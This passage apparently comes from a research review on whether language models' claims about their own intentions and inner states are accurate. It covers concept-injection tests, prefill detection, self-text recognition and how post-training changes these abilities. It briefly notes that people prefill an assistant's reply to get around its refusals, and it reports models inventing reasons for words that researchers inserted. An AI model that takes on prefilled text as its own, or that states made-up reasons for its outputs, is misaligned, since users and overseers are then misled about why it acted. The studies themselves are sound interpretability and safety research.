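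When Opus 4.1 accepted the forced word, it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two printed examples, the explanation is plausible enough for the model to assert it confidently. In the other, the "bread" example, the model starts to justify the word, recognises that its justification is bizarre and backs away from it. Lindsey did not count such retreats as apologies, so some of the responses counted as acceptances were half-hearted.

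The experiment is evidence against any account in which the text alone determines what a model says about its intentions. A model that inferred its intentions only from the visible words would give the same answers with and without the injection. But whenever the injection led the model to accept the word as intended, the model was wrong, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent plan. The result shows that the model's claim depends on its earlier internal state, which makes the claim trustworthy only when that state is a real plan.

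Another possibility is that the injection changed how the model read the sentence, rather than giving it a plan to say "bread". The clock could then have seemed related to bread, and the model could have worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural reply. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with the wrong things. The paper treats rereading the input and consulting a finished plan as two ends of a spectrum, with many intermediate states that the model might use.

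### Swapping the stored question

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the same issue by instead altering what the model had stored about the user's question. They told Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, that there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question, examine its answer and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

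In each of eight pairs of questions, one left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and the other named a topic, such as "Describe haggis". Both then asked the model to explain why it found the topic interesting. To make the prefills, the researchers took the opening of the model's answer to the specific question and placed it after the open question.

Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the internal values that the model had saved for the user's question with those from the other question in the pair. The visible text stayed the same, but whenever the model attended to the user's question, it used the values from the other one.

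The swap changed the model's verdict in both directions. When the model freely chose a food without a prefill, it correctly reported that nobody had written the opening of its answer. After the researchers swapped in the stored trace of "Describe haggis", it wrongly reported a prefill. This worked in all eight pairs for at least one starting point, and in five of the eight when the swap started at the first token of the answer.

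In the reverse test, the answer to the open question did begin with inserted text, and the swap made the stored question match that text. The researchers ran this test on the five pairs in which the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

| Open question | Stored question after the swap | Inserted answer began | Probability of "prefilled" after the swap |
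|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | Describe haggis | "Haggis is" | below 0.01 |
| Think of a sport | Tell me what makes hockey | "Hockey is an" | below 0.01 |
| Think of a chemical element | Tell me about mercury | "Mercury is a" | 0.16 |
| Think of an art form | I want to know about sculpture | "Sculpture is a" | below 0.01 |
| Think of a technology | Tell me about AI | "Artificial intelligence" | below 0.01 |

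The timing of the swap shows that the model makes the comparison when it has to give a verdict. If it had compared each word with its plan while writing and saved the result alongside the answer, a swap made after the answer was complete would not have changed the verdict. But the swap still reversed the verdict when the researchers made it at the end, as the model began to analyse its answer, so the model must have gone back to the stored question at that point and compared it with the answer.

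Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether this comparison was distinct from a simpler signal of surprise. Models represent how surprising each incoming word is, and their next predictions become less certain after surprising words. The researchers split the effect of the swap into a part along the internal directions for surprise and uncertainty and a part outside them. Adding only the surprise part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the rest reproduced the full effect. A model can apparently use different mechanisms to react to unexpected text in its own turn and to report on it.

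Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored values as the model's intent. That is plausible for a post-trained model, which tends to settle on a topic before its first word. But the swap replaced everything the model had stored about the question, including what the user had asked. If the model has chosen pizza and the stored question is about haggis, it could report a prefill because the two don't match, without consulting any plan.

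The opposite direction is harder to explain that way, because haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", and the model still flagged it before the swap. It could have detected either that haggis was not the food it had been about to name or that "Haggis is" was an odd way to begin. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could swap only the part of the stored values that represents the expected topic and leave the rest of the question in place.

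Style can't be the whole basis of the model's verdicts, even if it is all that the model mentions. In one published transcript, the model correctly identified a prefilled answer about the colour blue and explained that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. In another, it correctly recognised its own answer about quantum entanglement and cited the natural flow of the writing. Such reasons are to be expected, because the instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. But the swap reversed verdicts while leaving the answer, and therefore its style, unchanged.

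### Inserted preferences that look plausible

The word "bread" is easy to recognize as an insertion when it follows a sentence about a clock. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested insertions that would be harder to spot. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, and asked each one in seven different wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way every time, then inserted text that argued for the other option.

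The inserted text was part of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier answer in the conversation. The researchers then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its previous text, and it had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where the text was, and never disowned text it had written. A denial from this model is therefore strong evidence that a text was inserted, but a claim of authorship is only weak evidence that the model wrote it. Suppose half of a set of texts are inserted and half are the model's own. If the model disowns a text, that text was almost certainly inserted. If the model claims a text, the probability that it was inserted falls only from 50 percent to 39 percent at the higher detection rate (65 / 165), or to 48 percent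 at the lower one (91 / 191).

The detection rate depended on how Wang and colleagues asked. With the most effective prompt they tried, Opus 4.5 identified 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. The model apparently had much more information about the source of the text than its one-word answers showed.

Opus 4.5 also often returned to its usual preference without recognising that anyone had interfered. This happened in 12 percent of trials when the inserted text opened the answer, 25 percent when it was in the reasoning and 28 percent when it was an earlier answer. In one published example, the inserted opening praises blockbuster games, and the model goes on to write that, if it is honest about its own perspective, it leans towards indie games. It corrects the preference but treats the praise as its own words.

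Conversely, in 28 percent of trials with an inserted opening, the model said that the text was not its own but still followed the inserted preference. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model disowns the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affects whether it returns to its usual answer. If the model were checking the text against a stored plan to say "indie games", a mismatch in preference should be the stronger reason to disown it. The results therefore fit the explanation that models recognize their text by style at least as well as they fit a plan check.

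### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing what

Lindsey's other main test examines more directly how much a model knows about its own state. The researcher tells the model that they may inject a "thought" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best settings. They did not claim to detect anything when there was no injection.

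Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the layer with the highest detection rate, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in control trials, where nothing was injected.

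The wrong answers suggest that the models were guessing. Qwen named "apple" in 74.8 percent of its 4,733 wrong identifications, whatever the concept was. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the response, and correct ones often came later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the response began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but in most of the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect an anomaly but not its content. A correct name comes mainly from the continuing injection, which makes the model more likely to mention the concept.

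They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal is followed by an invented explanation. If the same holds for questions about intention, a model might correctly detect that a word was not its own and still be wrong about everything else it said. "Apple" would then be equivalent to a made-up reason for saying "bread".

The finding does not fully apply to the forced word. A general alarm would respond the same way to any injected concept, whereas Lindsey's effect required the concept to match the word. The model must therefore compare content in some way, even if it cannot describe what it compared. The difference in layers also suggests that the two tasks use different mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to knowledge of injections.

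### The entropy objection

A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, argues that even the sense of an anomaly may be an illusion. In tests on 14 open models, injecting each of 50 concepts made the models more likely to say "yes" when asked whether they detected a thought, but it had a similar effect on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The difference between the two kinds of question averaged close to zero across the models, though some showed large differences in one direction or the other.

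The post's explanation is that an injection makes the model less certain of any answer, so a firm "yes" or "no" shifts towards the opposite answer. When the questions were reversed so that the right answer was "yes", several models shifted towards "no", but others did not. Once a model has said "yes", the still-active injection makes it likely to name the concept.

Lindsey tested for a general bias towards "yes" and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. According to the post, however, counting answers can hide a shift in the probabilities. If an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 55, a probability of 0.01 percent rises to about 0.5 percent, and almost every answer is still "no". The same injection raises a probability of 10 percent to about 86 percent, so most answers become "yes".

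The post also reports a test of whether the models' answers depended on which concept was injected. The question mentioned one concept, such as oceans, and the injected concept was either the same or very different, such as masquerades. A model that could read its own state should have said "yes" more often when the two matched, but no model showed a significant difference.

In a comment below the post, a researcher on a related study, *Latent introspection* by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, objects that the injection should not have stayed on while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch it off beforehand, so it cannot push the concept's name directly into the answer, and the model can still identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald are not fully convinced by this either. They argue that traces of the injected concept may survive in the stored values and influence the answer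 without the model having recognised them as its own state.

The entropy explanation fits the forced-word result less well. The injection ended before the forced word appeared, so it was not active while the model answered. If the injection had merely made the model less certain, a random concept should have reduced the apologies as much as the matching one did. The post accepts that some models use earlier internal states to decide whether a prefilled output was theirs, but argues that depending on an internal state is not enough for introspection, since a thermometer reading also depends on the state of the thermometer.

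Attempts to repeat the original detection test have had conflicting results. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, found that Llama 3.1 8B named the injected concept 20 percent of the time, the same rate as the far more capable Claude Opus models. Another forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no successes in 400 trials with a model about fifty times as large. The choice of layer may partly explain why Lederman and Mahowald got a different result with the same large model. They found the strongest effect at layer 30 and little detection at layer 70, while the failed attempt used injections at layers 70 to 100.

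### Depending on a plan and gaining from it

General doubts about introspection start with training. Pretraining rewards models for predicting other people's text, and it is not obvious why examining their own internal states would help them do that. The language test by Song and colleagues supports this doubt, since the models showed no special access to their own probabilities.

Lindsey suggests two ways a plan check could still be useful. Knowing whether the latest word was expected helps a network estimate how predictable the following text will be. An assistant also benefits from detecting prefills, which are words a user has written into its response, because people use them to get around its refusals. The network has already computed its predictions for the earlier positions, so reusing them may be easier than computing them again.

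Song and colleagues' results are compatible with Lindsey's because the two experiments measure different things. Lindsey showed that a model's verdict depends on its earlier state. Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers are more accurate than those a similar model would give. In the forced-word experiment, a person who read only the conversation would also call "bread" an accident. Without an injection, the plan and the text lead to the same verdict, so the experiment does not show that access to the plan makes the model more accurate.

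A better test would insert a plausible word that the model had not planned. The assistant version of Gemma 3 4B, for example, almost always answers 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30. An experimenter could replace 17 with 23 and ask the model whether it meant to give that answer. To a reader without access to the model, 23 looks as reasonable as 17. A model that regularly answered no for 23 and yes for 17 would be using information that the text does not contain.

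### A planned word, a foreign word and a lucky draw

Even a perfect check for a plan would not show whether the model chose the 3 in the opening exchange. The network's state before sampling would have been the same whichever number came out, so examining that state can show only that 3 was among the likely answers.

Suppose the model outputs "I meant that" whenever a number had a probability of at least 0.05 before the draw. With the probabilities from that example, it would label every 7, 3 and 8 as intended, which covers 75 percent of its answers. It would label the remaining quarter as accidents, because the other seven numbers each had a probability of about 0.036. But a random draw produced all of these answers in the same way. The check only measures how likely an answer was, which helps to spot foreign text but does not separate choices from accidents. It would also label a 3 as intended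 if someone else had inserted it.

The accuracy of a claim of intention therefore depends on how strong the claim is. "I was going to say 17" is accurate for Gemma, because almost every draw would have produced 17. "I meant to give an ordinary-looking number" may be accurate for the 3, if the network had represented that aim. "I chose 3 instead of 7" is false, because the network did not make that selection.

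Longer outputs give more opportunity for accurate claims of intention. If a model has settled on a rhyme before it starts a line, its claim that it was working towards that word is accurate. If several rhymes were about equally likely, an earlier random draw may have determined which one was chosen. The later words then depend on a real plan, even though the plan arose partly by chance.

The reason a model gives for its choice needs separate evidence. Finding "17" in the stored plan shows that the network was going to say 17, but not why. The explanation lies mostly in training, which the stored plan need not record. Opus 4.1 gave reasons for words that Lindsey had picked at random, and it could also make up a reason for a word it had really planned. To test a stated reason, an experimenter would have to change the factor the model mentions and see whether the answer changes. For example,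 if Gemma says it picked 17 because 17 is prime, the experimenter could ask for a number that isn't prime and check whether the model still favours 17.

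## What base models show

A base model has not been trained as an assistant, so it can help distinguish the four explanations. If the habit comes from human writing, a base model should already give reasons for a 3 when it continues a conversation between people. If raters reward reasons, reasons should become much more common during preference training. If post-training only selects a character, reasons should appear as soon as the base model's text introduces that character.

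If models describe sampled outputs as deliberate because they lack information about sampling, base models and their fine-tuned versions should make similar claims. If some of the claims are accurate, the two versions should differ in which claims they make rather than how many. A base model usually spreads probability over more possible continuations, so it has less of a plan to report, and its claims of intention should depend less on what it was about to write.

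The comparisons that researchers have published concern neighbouring abilities, such as noticing an altered internal state or recognising one's own writing.

### Claiming a thought that nobody injected

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) ran Lindsey's injected-thought test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the prompt, they told the model that they would inject a thought in half of the trials. For the base version, they wrote the conversation as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant".

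The base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 percent of the trials without an injection and in 39.5 to 41.7 percent of the trials with one, depending on the strength, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The post-trained version made no false claims, and at the best setting it reported about 38 percent of the injections.

The base model may have been writing a plausible transcript. If the researcher in it announces that half of the trials contain an injected thought, the AI character might well report one in about half of them. Macar and colleagues did not vary the announced rate for the base model. If the model reported injected thoughts less often when the prompt announced them in only 20 percent of trials, that would support this reading.

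Lindsey found much the same with Anthropic's models. The base models fairly often claimed to detect injected thoughts when nothing had been injected, and none correctly identified injected thoughts more often than it made these false claims. The finished Claude models made no false claims. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same base models but are post-trained to minimise refusals, with less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness. Some of these made many false claims. Whether post-training removes the false claims therefore depends on what it rewards.

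Gemma's lack of false claims also depended on the prompt. Macar and colleagues numbered the trials from 1 to 10, and some other numbers triggered false claims. "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples. False claims also returned when the post-trained model wrote about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or wrote a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state. In plain text without the usual chat format, or without any speaker labels, the model detected fewer injections but still made no false claims. Some of the false reports may be fiction rather than failed introspection, because a scene makes a better story if the AI notices something. They still show that post-training had not removed the model's ability to write such claims.

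### The training stage at which false claims stop

Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved after each stage of training to find where false reports of injected thoughts disappear. The base version often reported a thought when none had been injected. So did the version after supervised fine-tuning, which reported a thought 11.5 percentage points less often with an injection than without one. False reports fell almost to zero only after preference training, when the model reported a thought 9.8 points more often with an injection than without one.

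The preference training was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each example contains a request with a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₀, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log (π(y₀) / π₀(y₀)) ] )

where π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model should stay to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains on the rejected one. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model only sees replies to copy.

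To test whether this contrast matters, Macar and colleagues trained copies of the supervised fine-tuned version in different ways on the same 5,000 pairs.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-claim rate, in points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting probabilities | +12.8 |
| DPO with "preferred" and "rejected" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with the two labels reversed | −21.8 |
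| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the rejected replies | −16.2 |

The model improved only when training paired the preferred replies with worse ones and correctly labeled which was which. Training on the preferred replies alone did not help. Applying DPO directly to the base model also worked, with a result of +8.4.

The subject of the pairs mattered surprisingly little. Pairs about mathematics alone produced +7.8, and pairs about programming alone +8.3, although neither set was about injected thoughts. Preference training can therefore change what a model claims about itself even if no rater judged such a claim. A jump at preference training would not prove that raters liked reasons for numbers, which complicates the prediction about rewarded reasons.

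Preference training does not fully explain Gemma's result. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the base version, their best result was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own post-trained model. They did not identify how post-training produces the change, but they found part of the resulting mechanism. In the post-trained model, certain internal features promote the answer "No" by default, and an injection triggers many weak signals that together switch those features off. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

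The post-trained model's default answer is partly a learned denial, which suppresses real detections as well as false ones. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that the model uses to refuse requests, its detection rate at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false claims rose from zero to 7.3 percent.

In this task, post-training suppresses, rather than creates, an unfounded claim about an inner event. The same training might not affect the reasons a model gives for picking 3. An assistant that has learned to deny having thoughts can answer a question about injected thoughts with the same denial, but "everybody picks 7" doesn't mention thoughts and sounds like an ordinary helpful reply.

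### Certainty about its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared base and post-trained models by measuring the entropy of their next-token predictions as they processed text by different writers. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms. At 0.02 nats the next token is almost certain, while 1.74 nats corresponds to a choice among about 5.7 equally likely tokens.

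To test whether chat replies are simply more predictable than web pages, Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama and four other assistants answer the same 20 questions, then measured Llama's certainty on each set of answers. Llama was most certain on its own answers, especially when they appeared in the assistant's turn. Each of the other four models was also most certain on its own answers.

The base version of Llama showed no such difference, but that comparison is weak because the post-trained version had written the answers. A better comparison comes from OLMo 3 32B, where each saved version read both its own replies and other models' replies.

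| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | No real difference | No real difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | More certain | Less certain |
| After DPO | More certain | More certain |
| After reinforcement learning | Slightly larger advantage | Larger advantage |

Among post-trained models, the advantage for their own text also depended on size. It was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters, grew with each larger size class, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested only two or three models per class, but the trend is a reason not to draw general conclusions from small models.

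### Surprise before post-training

Base models do respond to unexpected tokens. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If a model samples at temperature 1, the average surprise equals the entropy H, so an individual token can be more or less surprising than expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey added different tokens to the same text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

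ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

The slope a was about the same for the base Llama on web text, the post-trained Llama on web text and the post-trained Llama at the start of a chat reply. In all three cases, the more surprising a token was, the less certain the model was afterwards. The constant b was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

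A surprise signal would do little to explain the 3 in the opening exchange. With the invented probabilities used there, the 3 has a surprise of −ln 0.20, or 1.61 nats, which is slightly below the average of 1.81 nats (the entropy over the ten numbers). The 7 has a surprise of 0.92 nats, and each of the seven unlikely numbers has a surprise of 3.33 nats. By this measure the 3 was ordinary, even though only a random draw produced it instead of the 7.

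The reaction to surprise may explain why supervised fine-tuning is enough to make a model more certain about its own replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a possible cascade in which training on the assistant's turns makes the network more confident there, so its replies contain more unsurprising tokens, which make its next predictions more certain still. The base model already has this reaction to surprise, and the cascade doesn't require the model to describe itself.

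Correctly reporting an injected thought is harder because the model must say yes when a thought was injected and no when none was, and both answers can be fluent. Supervised fine-tuning teaches fluent assistant dialogue. Preference training also makes worse replies less likely relative to better ones, which may teach the model to avoid fluent but unfounded claims. The failure of training on randomly labelled pairs fits this explanation, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the two studies used different releases of OLMo.

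### Topics chosen in advance

Post-training also changes how much of a model's answer is determined before it writes its first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama the eight open requests from their question-swapping experiment, such as "Think of a food", and sampled 50 completions of each at temperature 1. For every request, the post-trained version named fewer different topics and repeated its most common one more often than the base version did.

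How much a model's answers vary between runs affects whether its claim of intention is true. Suppose a post-trained model names pizza in 45 of 50 runs, while a base model names each of ten foods five times. "I was going to say pizza" describes the first model well. The second model had about a 0.1 probability of naming pizza, so the same sentence would describe a chance result as intended.

Ansari measured a similar narrowing for random numbers. Some outputs therefore become less accidental after post-training. If assistants claim to have intended their words more often than base models do, some of the additional claims could be accurate.

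Asvin G. and Lindsey also started the models' replies with a few words about a particular topic, such as haggis. The request before these words was either specific (describe haggis) or open (think of any food). In all eight pairs, the post-trained Llama wrote the rest of its reply with less certainty after the open request, while the base version showed the opposite pattern. After an open request, words like "Haggis is" may give the base model a topic it had not yet settled on, but conflict with the food the post-trained model was about to name.

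This result supports the view that post-trained models have plans that inserted text can contradict. But it concerns the certainty of later words, not how the model would describe them. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not ask a base model to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer.

### Recognising its own writing

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B one text at a time, some written by the model and some by people, and asked whether the model had written it. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

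| Kind of text | Chat version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat version did better than chance on every set except the Wikipedia answers. The base version never did.

In another test, the model saw two texts side by side and had to pick its own. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the chat version could still tell its own writing from a person's, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other AI models. It may therefore have recognised the general style of an assistant more than its own. Before the trimming, the base version picked up on length, a useful clue, but used it the wrong way round. It treated length as a sign that someone else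 had written the text, although its own news summaries were longer than the human ones.

The base and chat versions differed less in their internal activity than in their answers. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the network's activity that responded slightly more strongly to self-written text in both versions. That activity correlated with the answer only in the chat version, and only weakly (between 0.11 and 0.14 in size). Removing the direction reduced the chat version's claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent but had no effect on the base version.

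Post-training thus seems to connect an existing signal to the answer "I wrote this", but the answer can still be wrong. When Ackerman and Panickssery artificially strengthened the same direction, the chat version claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits, which it had previously attributed to a journalist.

They attribute the chat version's success to experience with its own outputs during post-training. But the cause may instead be training on one character's replies, regardless of who wrote them. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model usually learns from replies prepared in advance, yet these stages were enough to make OLMo more certain about its own text.

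### How the explanations fare

These comparisons count against the idea that post-training creates unfounded claims about inner events. Base versions of Gemma, OLMo and Claude made such claims before being trained as assistants. The claims must come from pretraining and the prompt, which favours the explanation that models learn them from training text.

A base model's claims that its outputs were deliberate don't necessarily come from human self-description. When a recent base model continues a conversation in which a researcher questions an AI, it may be imitating chatbot transcripts or stories about AI, which fits the milder persona account. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, the character that post-training selects usually says no.

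The question "Why did you choose 3?" implies that the model made a choice. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the components of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a stated opinion into the answer already exist in the base version, and that post-training amplifies them. A base model might therefore also accept the implied choice, though less readily than a post-trained model.

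These results give some indirect support to the idea that models describe sampled outputs as deliberate because they lack a concept of sampling. Base models internally represent how surprising a text is and, to some extent, whether they wrote it, but their answers make little use of either. A network could similarly contain information about a word's probability without using it to explain why the word appeared. None of these experiments asked a model about chance, so they do not show whether any stage of training teaches models to describe their own words as sampled.

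The evidence that claims of intent can be accurate is better for post-trained models than for base models. Post-trained models settle on topics earlier, become less certain when inserted text departs from those topics, and sometimes correctly report injections and authorship. When a base model writes "I meant to say that," the sentence is more likely to be just a plausible line of dialogue.

### Whose "I" it is

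A base model has no turn of its own, so researchers have to write a conversation and have the model continue it. The "I" in the continuation may refer to anyone. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counted how often small models wrote as an AI speaking about itself. Pythia 410M, trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts were common, did so in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and a manual check found that all 62 were accidental.

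The base version of OLMo 2 1B, trained on more recent text, wrote such statements more often. But 74 percent of them came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When the prompt was a question, the rate was 0.8 percent. Continuations described an AI from the outside about 15 times as often as they had an AI describe itself. In the finished assistant, self-descriptions were nearly twice as common as outside descriptions, and Šekrst traces the change to supervised fine-tuning.

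Even then, the assistant did not always write as an AI. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human life, with birdsong and walks by a river, in 24 of 25 samples. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and the questions concerned consciousness, so the figures may not apply to the reasons large models give for their word choices. They still show why a base model's "I picked 3 because I like it" may be a line written for a human character rather than a statement about the network.

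The prompt format also complicates comparisons with base models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in the chat format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* had to avoid "I" and "you" in its comparison with base Llama, because post-training establishes which speaker each word refers to. If the base model gets plain text and the assistant gets its usual chat format, the two differ in both post-training and prompt format. Šekrst found that the format alone has a large effect, since assistants without it largely went back to describing themselves as the base model did.

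### A direct test

A brief search found no experiment in which researchers asked base and post-trained versions of the same model about a word that came from a random draw. Researchers could run one with existing open models.

Researchers would start with a family such as OLMo, which has public versions from each stage of training, and add a model such as Pythia, which was trained on text written before chatbots became widespread. They would give every version the same plain-text dialogues, and also give the post-trained versions those dialogues in their chat format. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used plain User and Assistant lines for 741 saved model versions and flagged those that failed simple questions with known answers. Researchers would need the same check here, because a model that cannot follow the dialogue might give few reasons simply by giving few sensible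 replies.

In each dialogue, one speaker would name a number or a colour and the other would ask about it. The first speaker would be the assistant in half of the dialogues and a person, Anna, in the other half, with the rest of the text unchanged. The question could be "Why did you choose 3?" in some dialogues and the more neutral "How did that 3 come about?" in others. The model would answer freely, and judges who do not know which version of the dialogue a reply came from would sort the replies into those that give a reason, report no particular reason, mention chance, or call the word a mistake.

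A sampled 3 and an inserted 3 leave the network in the same state if the preceding text is identical. The useful comparison is therefore between a word the model was likely to write and an equally ordinary one it was very unlikely to write, such as 17 and 23 for the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B. For sampled words, the researchers should also compare answers that had similar probabilities in the base and assistant versions. Otherwise, they might compare a base model's defense of an unlikely word with an assistant's defense of a nearly certain one.

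| Explanation | Base model | Effect of post-training | Assistant's word and Anna's word | Likely word and unlikely inserted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Gives reasons often in human dialogue | Small | Reasons equally common | Reasons equally common if both look ordinary |
| Persona: rewarded reasons | Gives fewer reasons | Sharp rise at preference training | More reasons for the assistant's word | Reasons equally common |
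| Persona: selected character | Gives reasons once the text introduces the assistant | Small if the introduction is good | More reasons for the assistant's word, even in the base model | Reasons equally common |
| No concept of its own sampling | Rarely mentions chance | Small unless training covers sampling | Chance rarely mentioned for the assistant's word | Chance mentioned equally rarely |
| Some claims accurate | Claims depend little on earlier plans | Claims depend more on plans | Dependence strongest for the assistant's word | Model disowns the unlikely word more often |

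The test of the missing concept also needs a third speaker, another language model whose 3 each version has to explain.

With 400 differently worded dialogues in each condition, a rise from 50 to 60 percent in how often the model gives reasons would be almost three times its standard error, so the experiment could detect fairly modest effects. It could also show that the habit came from the training text and that post-training strengthened it only for the assistant. This would be the case if the base model gave reasons for half of the words, whoever said them, and preference training raised the rate to 90 percent for the assistant's words but left Anna's at 50.
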